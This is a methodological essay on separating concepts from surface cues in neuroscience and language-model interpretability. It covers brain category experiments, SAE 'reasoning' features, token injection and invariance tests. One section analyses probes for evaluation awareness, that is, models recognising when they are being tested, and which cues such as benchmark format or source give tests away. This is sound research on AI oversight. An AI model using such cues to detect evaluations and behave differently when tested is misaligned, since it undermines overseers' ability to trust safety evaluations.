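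He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, varied category, shape and level of detail independently. They used pictures of 16 animals and 16 tools, half of them round and half elongated, and filtered the pictures to keep only coarse shading or only fine detail. To check whether animals and tools of the same shape were visually matched, they applied 32 filters to each picture and averaged the results within each square of a 4 × 4 grid, which gave 512 numbers per picture. These numbers did not differ systematically between the two categories.

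In 20 participants, category had a large effect in all six areas studied (F between 45 and 124). Shape had a significant effect only in the two tool areas, where it was small (F below 6) and went in opposite directions. In all four animal areas, the preference for animals was also stronger in pictures with fine detail than in pictures with coarse shading. An experiment that matched the pictures by using only coarse ones would have found the preference but not its dependence on detail.

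When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 new participants and a different task, the category effects replicated well. The effects of the cues were less stable. Fine detail tended to raise the response of the animal areas in the original experiment but lower it in the repeat.

In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) argue that varying category and visual features independently is a stronger test for a category effect beyond those features than correcting for them statistically. They recommend doing both where possible. In an experiment they describe, two of them combined six categories with nine shapes, so that shape and category were uncorrelated across the 54 pictures. Activity in several brain areas followed both shape and category. If the two had been correlated, correcting for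 shape could have hidden the category effect. Bracci and colleagues also warn that such an effect doesn't prove that an area represents the category, because the brain may not use the information.

An experiment that varies category independently of one surface cue can still leave category confounded with another. Coggan, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The representation of shape and texture in category‐selective regions of ventral‐temporal cortex*, filtered pictures of faces and houses in four ways, which varied texture independently of category. Activity patterns in the face and place areas followed a measure of the pictures' shape but not a measure of their texture. However, faces had one overall shape and houses another under every filter, so the results can't distinguish a response to shape from a response to category.

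### Being tested, crossed with exam format

Devbunova used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The prompts came from these sources:

| | Tests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote |
| Free-form | MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU and ARC are sets of exam questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. MuTual tests whether a model can follow a dialogue. Devbunova took only the opening message from each conversation in ShareGPT and MuTual.

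To match lengths, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by number of characters and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, 1,076 in all. This matched only two of the four cells. The rewritten requests were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines were shorter than the ShareGPT messages. So length can't explain how a probe separates benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, but it could help a probe tell the free-form tests (MuTual) from the free-form requests (ShareGPT).

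DeepSeek-V3 first sorted each request by whether it resembled a question from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or none of them, then rewrote only those that matched a benchmark. It was instructed not to give answers, but some rewrites included them anyway. A probe trained in the usual way classified 55% to 70% of the rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The probe uses only the last token, so an answer at the end of a prompt changes its input. Without the clean-up, the experiment would have greatly underestimated the effect of format.

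Devbunova compared the standard probe described earlier, which was trained on only two of the cells, with one trained on all four. The figures below are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam format (A) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Requests in exam format (B) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
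| Free-form tests (C) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Free-form requests (D) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect of context (test or request) | 2.2 points | 95.7 points |
| Effect of format | 96.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Effect of the combination | 4.3 points | −8.7 points |

(The effects follow from the percentages.)

The standard probe responded almost entirely to format. Its context effect of 2.2 points could be an underestimate, because the probe might still give higher scores to the tests even though both free-form cells are at 0%. Computing an AUC within each format would show whether it does.

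### Context or source?

By contrast, the probe trained on all four cells seems to have learned the underlying concept, and Devbunova concludes that it did. But all the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT and none of the tests did, so a probe could also get every cell right by recognising where the text came from. Devbunova evaluated this probe on a random 20% of the prompts, which doesn't rule out that explanation because they came from the same sources as the other 80%.

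The exam-format cells make this explanation more likely. A biology question from MMLU and a biology question that DeepSeek made from a ShareGPT message both look like exam questions. Someone who knew what a test was but had never seen these datasets would struggle to tell them apart. The probe did so more than 90% of the time, so it probably used clues such as the subject or DeepSeek's writing style. It also did about as well at layer 8 as at layer 24, as we would expect if the clues were easy to detect, though a model might also recognise a test that early.

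Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified all of them as ordinary requests. This rules out the simplest version of the source explanation, in which the probe recognises ShareGPT and classifies everything else as a test. The result is consistent with a probe that recognises its four training benchmarks and classifies everything else as a request, but also with one that detects tests, if the model represents these prompts as requests from real users. However, Devbunova notes that an earlier study's probes consistently classified safety benchmarks as tests.

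Settling this would require extending leave-one-dataset-out testing to all four cells, with at least two sources for each. One could train on MMLU, MuTual and ShareGPT, then test on ARC, a different dialogue benchmark, real messages from another chat collection, and exam-style rewrites of those messages by a different model. If the context effect stayed near 96 points, the probe would have learned something that these sources share. If it fell towards zero, the probe would have learned to recognise datasets. Leaving out only a benchmark or only ShareGPT would not be enough, because the probe could still pass by recognising whichever was left in.

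### Probes on unfamiliar sources

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) came close to this test. They used other data to build probes for ten Gemma models, then applied the probes to Devbunova's crossed prompts. At each model's best layer, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.75. Averaged over all layers, it was between 0.46 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.51 across the ten models, which is about chance. The best layer ranged from layer 2 to layer 47 and was chosen by its score on the test data, which inflates the best-layer results. These probes were simpler than Devbunova's and were built for different models, so the comparison isn't exact. But the results give little reason to think that a probe that succeeds on the four cells would also succeed on new sources.

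Nayan and colleagues also asked 32 models directly whether the prompts were tests. The highest AUC was 0.622, and another model scored 0.329, which is further below chance than the highest score is above it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's study, fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed prompts. Nayan and colleagues conclude that much of what looked like recognition of tests was recognition of their format. This seems right, though the correct answer for many of these prompts depends only on their source, so even a model that understood tests perfectly might score poorly.

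They still argue that the models have an internal representation of being tested that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that kept an AUC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts in another dataset, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the rewrites they report for this probe added text before or after each prompt, so the original wording could still contain whatever cue the probe had learned. The result therefore doesn't separate context from format as a crossed design would. A probe built from a difference of averages stayed near chance on the same prompts.

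An exploratory analysis of a smaller Gemma model measured SAE features in each cell. The table shows two features that, in an uncrossed comparison, had been more active on tests than on ordinary requests.

| Average activation | Feature 15800 | Feature 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam format | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Requests in exam format | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Free-form tests | 0.04 | 44.6 |
| Free-form requests | 1.0 | 13.8 |
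| The same free-form requests, rewritten formally | 1.1 | 46.6 |

Feature 15800 is a real example of an effect that depends on the combination of context and format. It is active almost only on the original benchmark questions, so the combination accounts for 11.6, compared with 4.8 for context and 6.5 for format. The words most closely associated with the feature include "Statements" and the Spanish for "statement", so it may respond to typical benchmark wording.

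Feature 547 is barely active on exam-format prompts, whether or not they are tests. Among free-form prompts, it is much more active on tests than on ordinary requests, but rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal style raises its activation just as much without making them tests. In a matched comparison of free-form prompts, the difference could therefore look like an effect of context.

Other studies match the training texts but not the test texts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Because the prompts in each pair match closely, the directions don't reflect layout or length, though they can still reflect words like "evaluator". They tested the directions on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations,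 and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but below chance at several layers, mainly in the Olmo models.

Neither WildChat nor MASK was used to find the directions, so they can't have been fitted to recognise these datasets. But every request came from WildChat and every test from MASK, so a direction that tracks length or tone could also separate the two. In one model, the AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then settled around chance, which looks more like a response to wording than a representation of the situation. Heidari and colleagues compared their directions with random ones, which scored lower, but random directions would also score lower than a good format detector.

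*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a stricter set-up for some of its probes. The positive examples are taken just before a model first writes that it may be taking a test. The negative examples come from reasoning that never mentions this, and are matched for sentence length and format. The probe reads the token before the sentence, so its input excludes the words that would reveal the label. These probes are also trained and tested on different benchmarks. This reduces the risk that they learn to recognise datasets, although the reasoning that leads up to such a remark may have a distinctive vocabulary.

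### Filling the rare cells

The quality of a crossed design depends on texts that rarely occur. For "being tested", these are ordinary requests in exam format and tests that look like chat. Some ordinary requests in exam format are easy to find, because students paste multiple-choice homework into chatbots. Tests that look like chat are harder to find, because the text has to look casual and still give a careful reader reason to suspect a test. One example might be a chatty message in which the user has left a password and evidence of fraud in the same folder, which is an unlikely coincidence.

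Examples of some combinations of concept and surface may be almost impossible to find. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collects real tasks from the institute's own use of the coding tool Claude Code, so that researchers can tell whether a model recognizes a test from the task or from its surroundings. But many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so real examples would be scarce, and a model might have good reason to suspect a test whenever it saw such a task.

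A language model used to write the missing texts will add cues of its own. In Devbunova's crossed data, DeepSeek wrote every exam-format request and none of the exam-format tests, so its style identified the requests perfectly. Having the same model rewrite the texts in all four cells, including those already in the right format, removes this problem. If a probe stops classifying MMLU questions as tests once DeepSeek has rephrased them, it was relying on their original wording. A further check is to have two models rewrite the texts and keep one model's versions for testing. Reading a sample from each cell can also catch problems like the leaked answers.

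Before running the network, it helps to have people sort the texts by concept without knowing which cell each came from. If they can't tell the tests from the requests, the label depends on information that isn't in the text, and a probe that succeeds must be using something else. Each cell also needs several templates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that the ranking of models by evaluation awareness changes with the prompt, a problem that averaging over prompts can fix but adding test items can't.

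Each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations. One concept and five cues make 64, and few researchers will want to write good texts for all of them. They can instead toss a coin to decide each cue for each text. The cues are then uncorrelated with the concept and with one another on average, so 640 texts can be enough to estimate the separate effects, even though each combination gets only about ten texts.

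### Why subtracting a cue is weaker

When the rare texts don't exist, researchers often measure the cue and remove its effect with a regression, as Proklova and colleagues did with appearance. They predict a component's response from both the concept and the cue, and take the concept's coefficient as the effect that remains. This works poorly when the concept and cue usually occur together. Suppose there are equal numbers of tests and requests, and 90% of the tests but only 10% of the requests are in exam format. The correlation ρ between concept and format is then 0.8, and estimating the concept's effect as precisely as in a crossed design would take 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 2.8, times as many texts. At a correlation of 0.99 it would take 50 times as many, and at 1 it would be impossible.

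More texts don't help if the measure of the cue is imperfect. Suppose a component detects exam format and nothing else, but the researcher's score for format is noisy, so that only a share λ of its variance reflects the real format. In standardised units, the regression will still give the concept a coefficient of

ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.7, the concept's coefficient is 0.43. A unit that detects only format therefore appears to respond substantially to the concept even after controlling for format, and a larger sample makes this false result more significant. In a crossed design, ρ is 0, so the coefficient is also 0, however badly the researcher measures format.

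Subtracting surface cues can also remove part of the concept. Bracci and colleagues discuss a study which found that a model of visual features and a model of categories explained the same variation in brain activity. But the features included "head" and "torso", which nearly name the category. Someone who treated words about lying as a surface cue and subtracted them from a deception feature would make the same mistake, and might conclude that a good feature detected nothing.

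Subtraction is most useful after matching or crossing, when only a small difference in the cue remains. Proklova and colleagues used it this way on pictures whose shapes they had already matched. They acknowledge, however, that a feature such as an animal's eyes might affect the brain's response without affecting how fast people find a picture, in which case the correction would not remove its effect.

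## Showing the component the surface without the concept

In a crossed design, text with the cue but not the concept is often the easiest combination to make. For example, a researcher can add "wait" and "therefore" to a shipping notice. If a supposed reasoning feature responds as strongly to that notice as to a worked solution, the added words are enough to explain its activity.

### Scrambled pictures

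Neuroscientists scramble pictures to keep surface features while removing the recognisable object, as Kanwisher's group did with black-and-white faces. A widely used method, phase scrambling, treats a picture as a sum of striped patterns. It keeps the strength of each pattern but randomises its phase, the position of its stripes. The scrambled picture has the same mix of coarse shading and fine detail as the original but looks like a patch of cloud.

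Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, used EEG to compare 19 participants' responses to intact and scrambled pictures of faces, bottles and houses. They made two scrambled versions of each picture, one scrambled as a whole and the other scrambled separately within each square of an 8 × 8 grid, which roughly preserves the object's outline. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds. At every moment they measured the pattern of voltages across 64 electrodes and checked whether patterns from the same category were more alike than patterns from different categories. The table shows when they were.

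| Pictures | Category patterns appear | Most distinct | Last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 ms | 150 ms | at least 800 ms |
| Scrambled within squares | 80 ms | 110 ms | 400 to 500 ms |
| Scrambled as a whole | 100 ms | 190 ms | 300 ms |

Scrambled pictures thus produced category patterns almost as early as intact ones, although they showed no recognisable objects. Until about 120 milliseconds, responses to intact pictures and to pictures scrambled within squares correlated as strongly as the noise in the recordings allowed. Visual statistics are enough to explain the response at 80 milliseconds, but a researcher who had tested only intact pictures might have concluded that the brain recognises a face by then.

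The later difference is harder to interpret. Category patterns for intact pictures outlasted the pictures, which Coggan and colleagues take as a sign that the brain was processing meaning. But they note that scrambling destroys edges, which depend on several striped patterns lining up in one place, so the late response could reflect shape. Their classifier results also complicate the interpretation. When they trained on responses to intact pictures and tested on responses to pictures scrambled within squares, or the reverse, accuracy was above chance for 40% of the time the picture was visible and 49% of the time after it disappeared. Participants also saw the scrambled pictures first and the intact ones last. This kept them from guessing the categories, but practice or tiredness could have contributed to the difference.

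Scrambling can also fail to remove the concept. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, participants reported recognising an object in a few of the phase-scrambled pictures. And it can add something new. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, found that early visual areas responded more strongly to scrambled objects than to intact ones. A scrambled picture is therefore an unusual stimulus in its own right. (Texforms, which are unrecognisable but keep more of an object's texture and form, are a gentler alternative.)

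### Inserting a component's favourite tokens

The nearest equivalent for text is shuffling the words, which keeps every token but breaks up the sentences. However, a shuffled threat still contains its threatening words, and a reader can often guess what it said. Token injection avoids this problem by starting with text that lacks the concept and adding a few of the tokens that most activate the component.

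Ma and colleagues used this test on candidate reasoning features in six open models. They tested each of the three parts of their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. They compared reasoning with ordinary text to test selectivity, injected typical phrases to test the feature's response to them, and paraphrased text to test whether the feature was stable under rewording.

For the first stage, they took 1,000 reasoning texts from either s1K-1.1, which has worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. They compared these with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general English text, and kept the 100 features whose activations differed most, as measured by Cohen's d. They cut every text to at most 64 tokens, which for a long solution is little more than the opening. This favours features that detect how solutions begin. A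 feature for noticing an error halfway through would have had little chance of being selected.

They then ranked tokens by how strongly each feature responded to them in the reasoning texts, and inserted the top ones into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight methods:

- three tokens placed at the start, spread through the passage, substituted for random words, or added as a list with commas
- two two-token sequences, or one three-token sequence, at random positions
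- two versions that inserted a token along with the words that usually come before it

Each feature's class depends on whichever method raised its activation most.

| Class | Increase in activation (d) | Chance that a passage with inserted tokens scores higher than one without |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
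| Context-dependent | under 0.2, or not significant | under 56% |

(The percentages assume bell-shaped activations.)

### How much the inserted tokens explain

Injection activated 43% to 96% of the candidates across the 22 configurations that Ma and colleagues tested, which are combinations of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method. They report the range for all 22 as 45% to 90%, but that is the range for their 14 main configurations.

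The lower end depends on counting small effects. A feature counts as weakly token-driven if a passage with inserted tokens outscores an untouched one only 56% of the time. If only large effects count, the range is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the two Gemma-2 models. "Most reasoning features are word detectors" is therefore a fair summary for only some models.

Using the best of eight methods produces few false positives by chance. With 500 passages in each condition, a measured d has a standard error of about 0.06, so a useless insertion would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. The bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues compare passages containing inserted tokens only with untouched passages, never with passages containing random tokens. Any three stray words would make a paragraph odd. In the one configuration where they compare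 methods, putting the tokens at the very start worked best for 70% of features, but this also changes how the passage opens.

The paper's own measurements give a reason to want this comparison. They include the share of each feature's activation that came from its top 30 tokens. If injection works because the feature detects the inserted tokens, features with more concentrated activation should respond more to it. But in six of the seven model layers in the main experiments, the reasoning texts that produced more concentrated features produced smaller injection effects. This may be because features selected on General Inquiry often respond to words such as "I" and "need", which ordinary passages already contain, so adding more would change little. Injecting random tokens would help to settle whether the features are detecting the inserted tokens.

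Comparing the injection effect with the difference that made the feature a candidate is more informative than the class.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Reasoning vs ordinary text (mean d) | Inserted tokens vs untouched text (mean d) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | s1K | 0.89 | 1.47 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | s1K | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% | 37% |
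| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | s1K | 0.84 | 0.54 | 45% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | General Inquiry | 0.78 | 0.52 | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | General Inquiry | 0.76 | 0.29 | 43% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | General Inquiry | 0.60 | 0.21 | 43% | 1% |

In the first two rows, a few tokens raised activation more than real reasoning did. This is strong evidence of sensitivity to surface cues, even with the missing comparison. In the Gemma-2 rows, the tokens reproduced about a third of the difference, so something else in the reasoning texts must account for the rest.

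Averages can hide this when a few features with very large activations dominate the mean, as they do in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The paper describes activation there after injection as reaching parity with reasoning text, based on a mean that rose from 417 to 550, against 558 for reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, against 144 for reasoning text, so by that measure the tokens closed only about a third of the gap.

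Inserted words can also bring some of the concept with them. GPT-2's sentiment direction would probably fail this test, even though it responds to negation and so tracks more than single words. The tokens it responds to most include strongly positive and negative words, and adding "dreadful" and "awful" to a neutral paragraph makes the paragraph more negative. Similarly, language models predict what comes next, and a correction is likely after "Wait,", so a component that represents "a correction is probably coming" should respond to the inserted word. The insertion rate is also unnaturally high, since three tokens in 64 is roughly 9 to 16 times the rate at which many reasoning models write "wait".

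### Look-alikes and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 features in each configuration that did not respond to the inserted tokens. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the reasoning texts that activated it most, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was a text that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded 50% of its highest value on the original texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text, which counted if activation fell below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had counted.

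None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations passed. Gemini labelled all of them confounds, 236 with high confidence. The 126 examinations in the other eight configurations had the same outcome.

Many of the published examples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B surely detects the phrase "First, I need to". A passage about wiping crumbs off a table that opened with the phrase activated the feature as much as the start of a word problem did, and the feature was barely active when Gemini rewrote the word problem without that opening.

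Other examples are weaker because it is unclear exactly what counts as reasoning. In one look-alike, the speaker looks up the recommended pressure for car tyres, works out which tyre is low and attaches the pump. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Both count as texts without reasoning, though many readers would call them practical reasoning. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they drop reasoning they were meant to keep. One original begins to work through where ethical problems arise in AI development, but its paraphrase only states where they are worst. A real reasoning feature ought to respond less to that version. Gemini both wrote these texts and gave the final verdict, so a second judge should have checked which of them contain reasoning.

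The stopping rule is also strict. A feature that responds correctly to 90% of look-alikes and 90% of paraphrases would still have a 79% chance of producing three failures of each kind, given 50 attempts at each. But it would fail within two rounds only about 0.5% of the time, whereas 75% of the 153 features for which the paper gives this figure failed that quickly. The tested features must have been much less reliable than 90%, at least on these texts.

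To support the paraphrase test, Ma and colleagues would need to report how often unedited reasoning texts fall below the same 5% threshold as the paraphrases. These features respond strongly to some reasoning texts and hardly at all to others, and Gemini paraphrased the texts with the strongest responses, so nearly any replacement would score lower. If half of the unedited texts fall below the threshold, a paraphrase that also does so is weak evidence that the change of wording mattered.

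The appendices report a simpler result that is harder to dismiss. When features were selected separately on the two collections of reasoning texts, the lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates must depend on something particular to one collection.

The paper also reports steering Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three candidate features, by adding the feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. It describes the effect as minimal changes or a loss of accuracy. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three features. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steering that produced 13.6% probably damaged the model's output in general, and the result neither supports nor refutes the label "reasoning".

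### Why sparse coding may favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SAE features might detect cues so often. It describes the model's activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The second part, g, is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, averages zero, and spreads evenly over n directions perpendicular to v₁. Its energy (squared length) averages 1.

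An ideal SAE that already knows all these directions chooses coefficients z to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are the directions. The first term punishes reconstruction errors, and the second punishes large coefficients. Because the directions are at right angles, each coefficient has its own solution. If h contains an amount x of some direction, then

z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0).

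Every amount shrinks by λ/2, and any amount smaller than that becomes zero. The cue is a single large amount, so it loses little. The varied content is many small amounts, each about b/√n in size, and as n grows most of them fall below the threshold. With u = λ√n/(2b) and φ the height of the standard bell curve, the energy that the SAE recovers from the varied part is on average at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u.

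If b = 1, λ = 0.5 and the cue has strength 1, the threshold is 0.25, so the cue's coefficient is 0.75 however much the rest varies.

| Directions of variation (n) | Typical amount in each | Bound on recovered energy | Exact value | Exact value without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.029 |

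The cue and the varied content start with equal energy. At 144 directions, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's energy and almost none of the varied content's.

The last column applies to SAEs that use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The Gemma SAEs that Cho and colleagues analyse are of this kind. The same asymmetry appears at the same threshold, but much more of the varied content survives. The theorem covers only SAEs that shrink coefficients, though Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

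The more important limitation is the assumption that g averages to zero, which means that different pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If models do represent reasoning along a shared direction, that direction is as constant across texts as "wait", and an SAE would favour it just as much. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE favours whatever is constant across a set of texts, but it cannot establish that the constant part is a word. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

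### When nothing passes a test

If a test rejects all 248 features, it may be that none of them should pass, or the test may reject everything. A positive control distinguishes these possibilities by running the same test on a case where the answer is known to be yes. Neither the paper nor its appendices include one.

If 248 features are a fair sample and none passes, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1.2% of such features would pass. If the test recognises 90% of real reasoning features, then at most 1.3% of the features are real. If it recognises only 10%, the limit rises to 12%, and if it never recognises one, the result puts no limit on how many are real.

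*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds a positive control to a test of SAE features in small Pythia models. The test measures whether removing a feature damages the model's predictions of the feature's supposed concept more than its other predictions. For the positive control, the researchers used the gradient of the concept token's score to build directions that should have this effect. In two layers of the smaller model, 90% of these directions passed the test, compared with 40% of the SAE features and none of the control features, which had similar activity but other concepts. Allowing for the cases the test misses, about 44% of the SAE features in those layers probably have the effect. In the larger model, many of the built directions had the wrong effect, so the positive control failed, and a feature's failure on the test in that model is little evidence about the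 feature.

A good positive control for a reasoning feature should detect something about as hard to recognise as reasoning. A feature for French text would pass too easily. Human readers could serve as a cheap first control. They would rate how much reasoning each original, paraphrase and look-alike contains, without knowing which is which. The researcher would then treat the ratings as activations and apply the same thresholds. If the ratings fail the test, a perfect reasoning feature would fail too, and the texts need to be rewritten.

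A stronger control would be a component inside a network. A researcher could train a small model on text in which a hidden variable, such as whether the narrator is checking a claim, affects what comes next across many wordings. A probe trained and checked on balanced examples would identify a component that tracks the variable, and that component should pass the full procedure.

The single-token features from Cho and colleagues can be used to test the injection method, because they are known to detect surface forms rather than concepts. On average, 92% of their activation falls on their top token, compared with 34% for other features. If injection fails to identify many of them as surface-form detectors, it is not sensitive enough.

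### Features that pass a similar test

Later work suggests that the zero can be avoided. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that ordinary SAEs learn word-like features because they encode one token at a time. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two kinds of token-level SAE, all on the same layer of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

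They tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after running into a problem). For each kind, they selected one feature per SAE and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then had a language model write two new versions of 100 held-out passages, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and one that kept the topic and some cue words but removed the reasoning. Because they had already fixed the feature and cutoff, they could not tune either to the new texts.

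A feature from the chunk SAE detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while features from the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Across all five kinds of reasoning, each SAE's score was the average of how often it detected reasoning without cue words and how often it did not respond to cue words without reasoning. A detector that never responds would score 50%. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. One chunk SAE design scored 59% to 64%, depending on the settings, which is still far from reliable.

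However, the comparison favours the chunk SAEs. Wang and colleagues removed or kept the words that most activated the *token-level* features, so the chunk features were never tested on look-alikes built from their own strongest cues. Scoring also matters, because a token-level feature can cross its cutoff at any token, which gives it hundreds of chances per passage. When they averaged one kind of token-level feature over chunks and reset its cutoff, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, but the share of cue-only passages it correctly did not fire on rose by 24 points.

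These results do not contradict Ma and colleagues, who limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing activations. They leave open the possibility that a feature responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that a model spreads its representation of reasoning over many features. Because they classify features as all or nothing, they would reject a mixed feature, and because they test features one at a time, they could miss a distributed representation.

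### A protocol for token injection

1. Choose the tokens on one half of the concept texts. Rank them by the component's average activation and require at least five occurrences, so that one odd sentence cannot put a word at the top. Set aside words that carry the concept themselves, such as "lied" for deception, and report them separately.

2. Insert one token in some passages and three in others, in texts of about 64 tokens. If one token does nearly as much as three, the result does not depend on an unnatural dose. Use several positions, and choose the most effective one on different passages from those used for the final score.

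3. Make comparison passages with random tokens in the same positions, matched for frequency and type, so that a random adverb replaces an adverb. A second set should use words that are common in the concept texts but do not activate this component. These show whether any text that sounds like reasoning has the same effect.

4. Report the share of the original difference that the tokens reproduce:

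   share = (F − R) / (C − U),

   where F is the average activation with favourite tokens, R with random tokens, C on concept texts and U on untouched text. If these are 9, 3, 10 and 2, the share is 0.75. A reasonable rule is to call a component token-driven if the share is clearly above 0.5, and to treat anything between 0.2 and 0.5 as a mixture. Single-token features should come out near 1 or higher on texts that contain their token, and the positive control should come out low.

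5. For components with a low share, write look-alikes and paraphrases, have independent readers check them, and report failure rates over a fixed number of texts. Run unedited concept texts through the same thresholds.

6. Match the test to the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature labelled as lexical need not survive a change of words. When counterexamples refute "reasoning" but fit "a speaker announcing the next step", the narrower label becomes the new hypothesis, and it needs fresh texts of its own.

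## Changing the surface while keeping the concept

An invariance test changes the surface of an input while keeping the concept, whereas look-alikes do the reverse. If a feature labelled "deception" responds to a lie in English and to the same lie in Finnish, it cannot be detecting an English phrase. It could still be detecting a name that appears in both versions, because each change of surface removes some cues and leaves others.

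| Change | Cues it removes | Cues it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Particular words and phrases | Names, numbers, topic vocabulary, layout |
| New layout | Templates, markup, line breaks | All the words |
| Number words for digits | The digits and their tokens | The rest of the sentence, how common each number is |
| Another language | Most words, some word order | Names, loanwords, digits, punctuation, layout |
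| Another script | Every letter, nearly every word token | Word order, sentence length, digits, punctuation |
| A picture instead of text | Words, grammar, layout | Captions, signs, logos, typical settings |

Changes lower in the table generally remove more cues, but a component that passes one of them can still fail those above it. For example, a phishing email translated into German may still contain "PayPal", "Account", a web address and a row of exclamation marks, all in their original places. A feature that detects web addresses would respond to both versions, but not to a reworded English email without a link. Combining changes is therefore better, for instance by translating a paraphrase and changing its layout, as in the crossed designs described earlier.

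Changing only a word's tokens alters the surface even less than rewording does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". It derived a direction from the activations that followed each split word and compared it with reference directions for all 500 words. The closest reference direction was the original word's in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when using only the directions of the fragments. The models evidently recombine the pieces, and the letters are the same in both versions, so a component's response to both is weak evidence that it represents an abstract concept.

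### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Neuroscience has a famous example of invariance from text to pictures. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such electrodes in eight patients to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. They first showed about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had activated a neuron.

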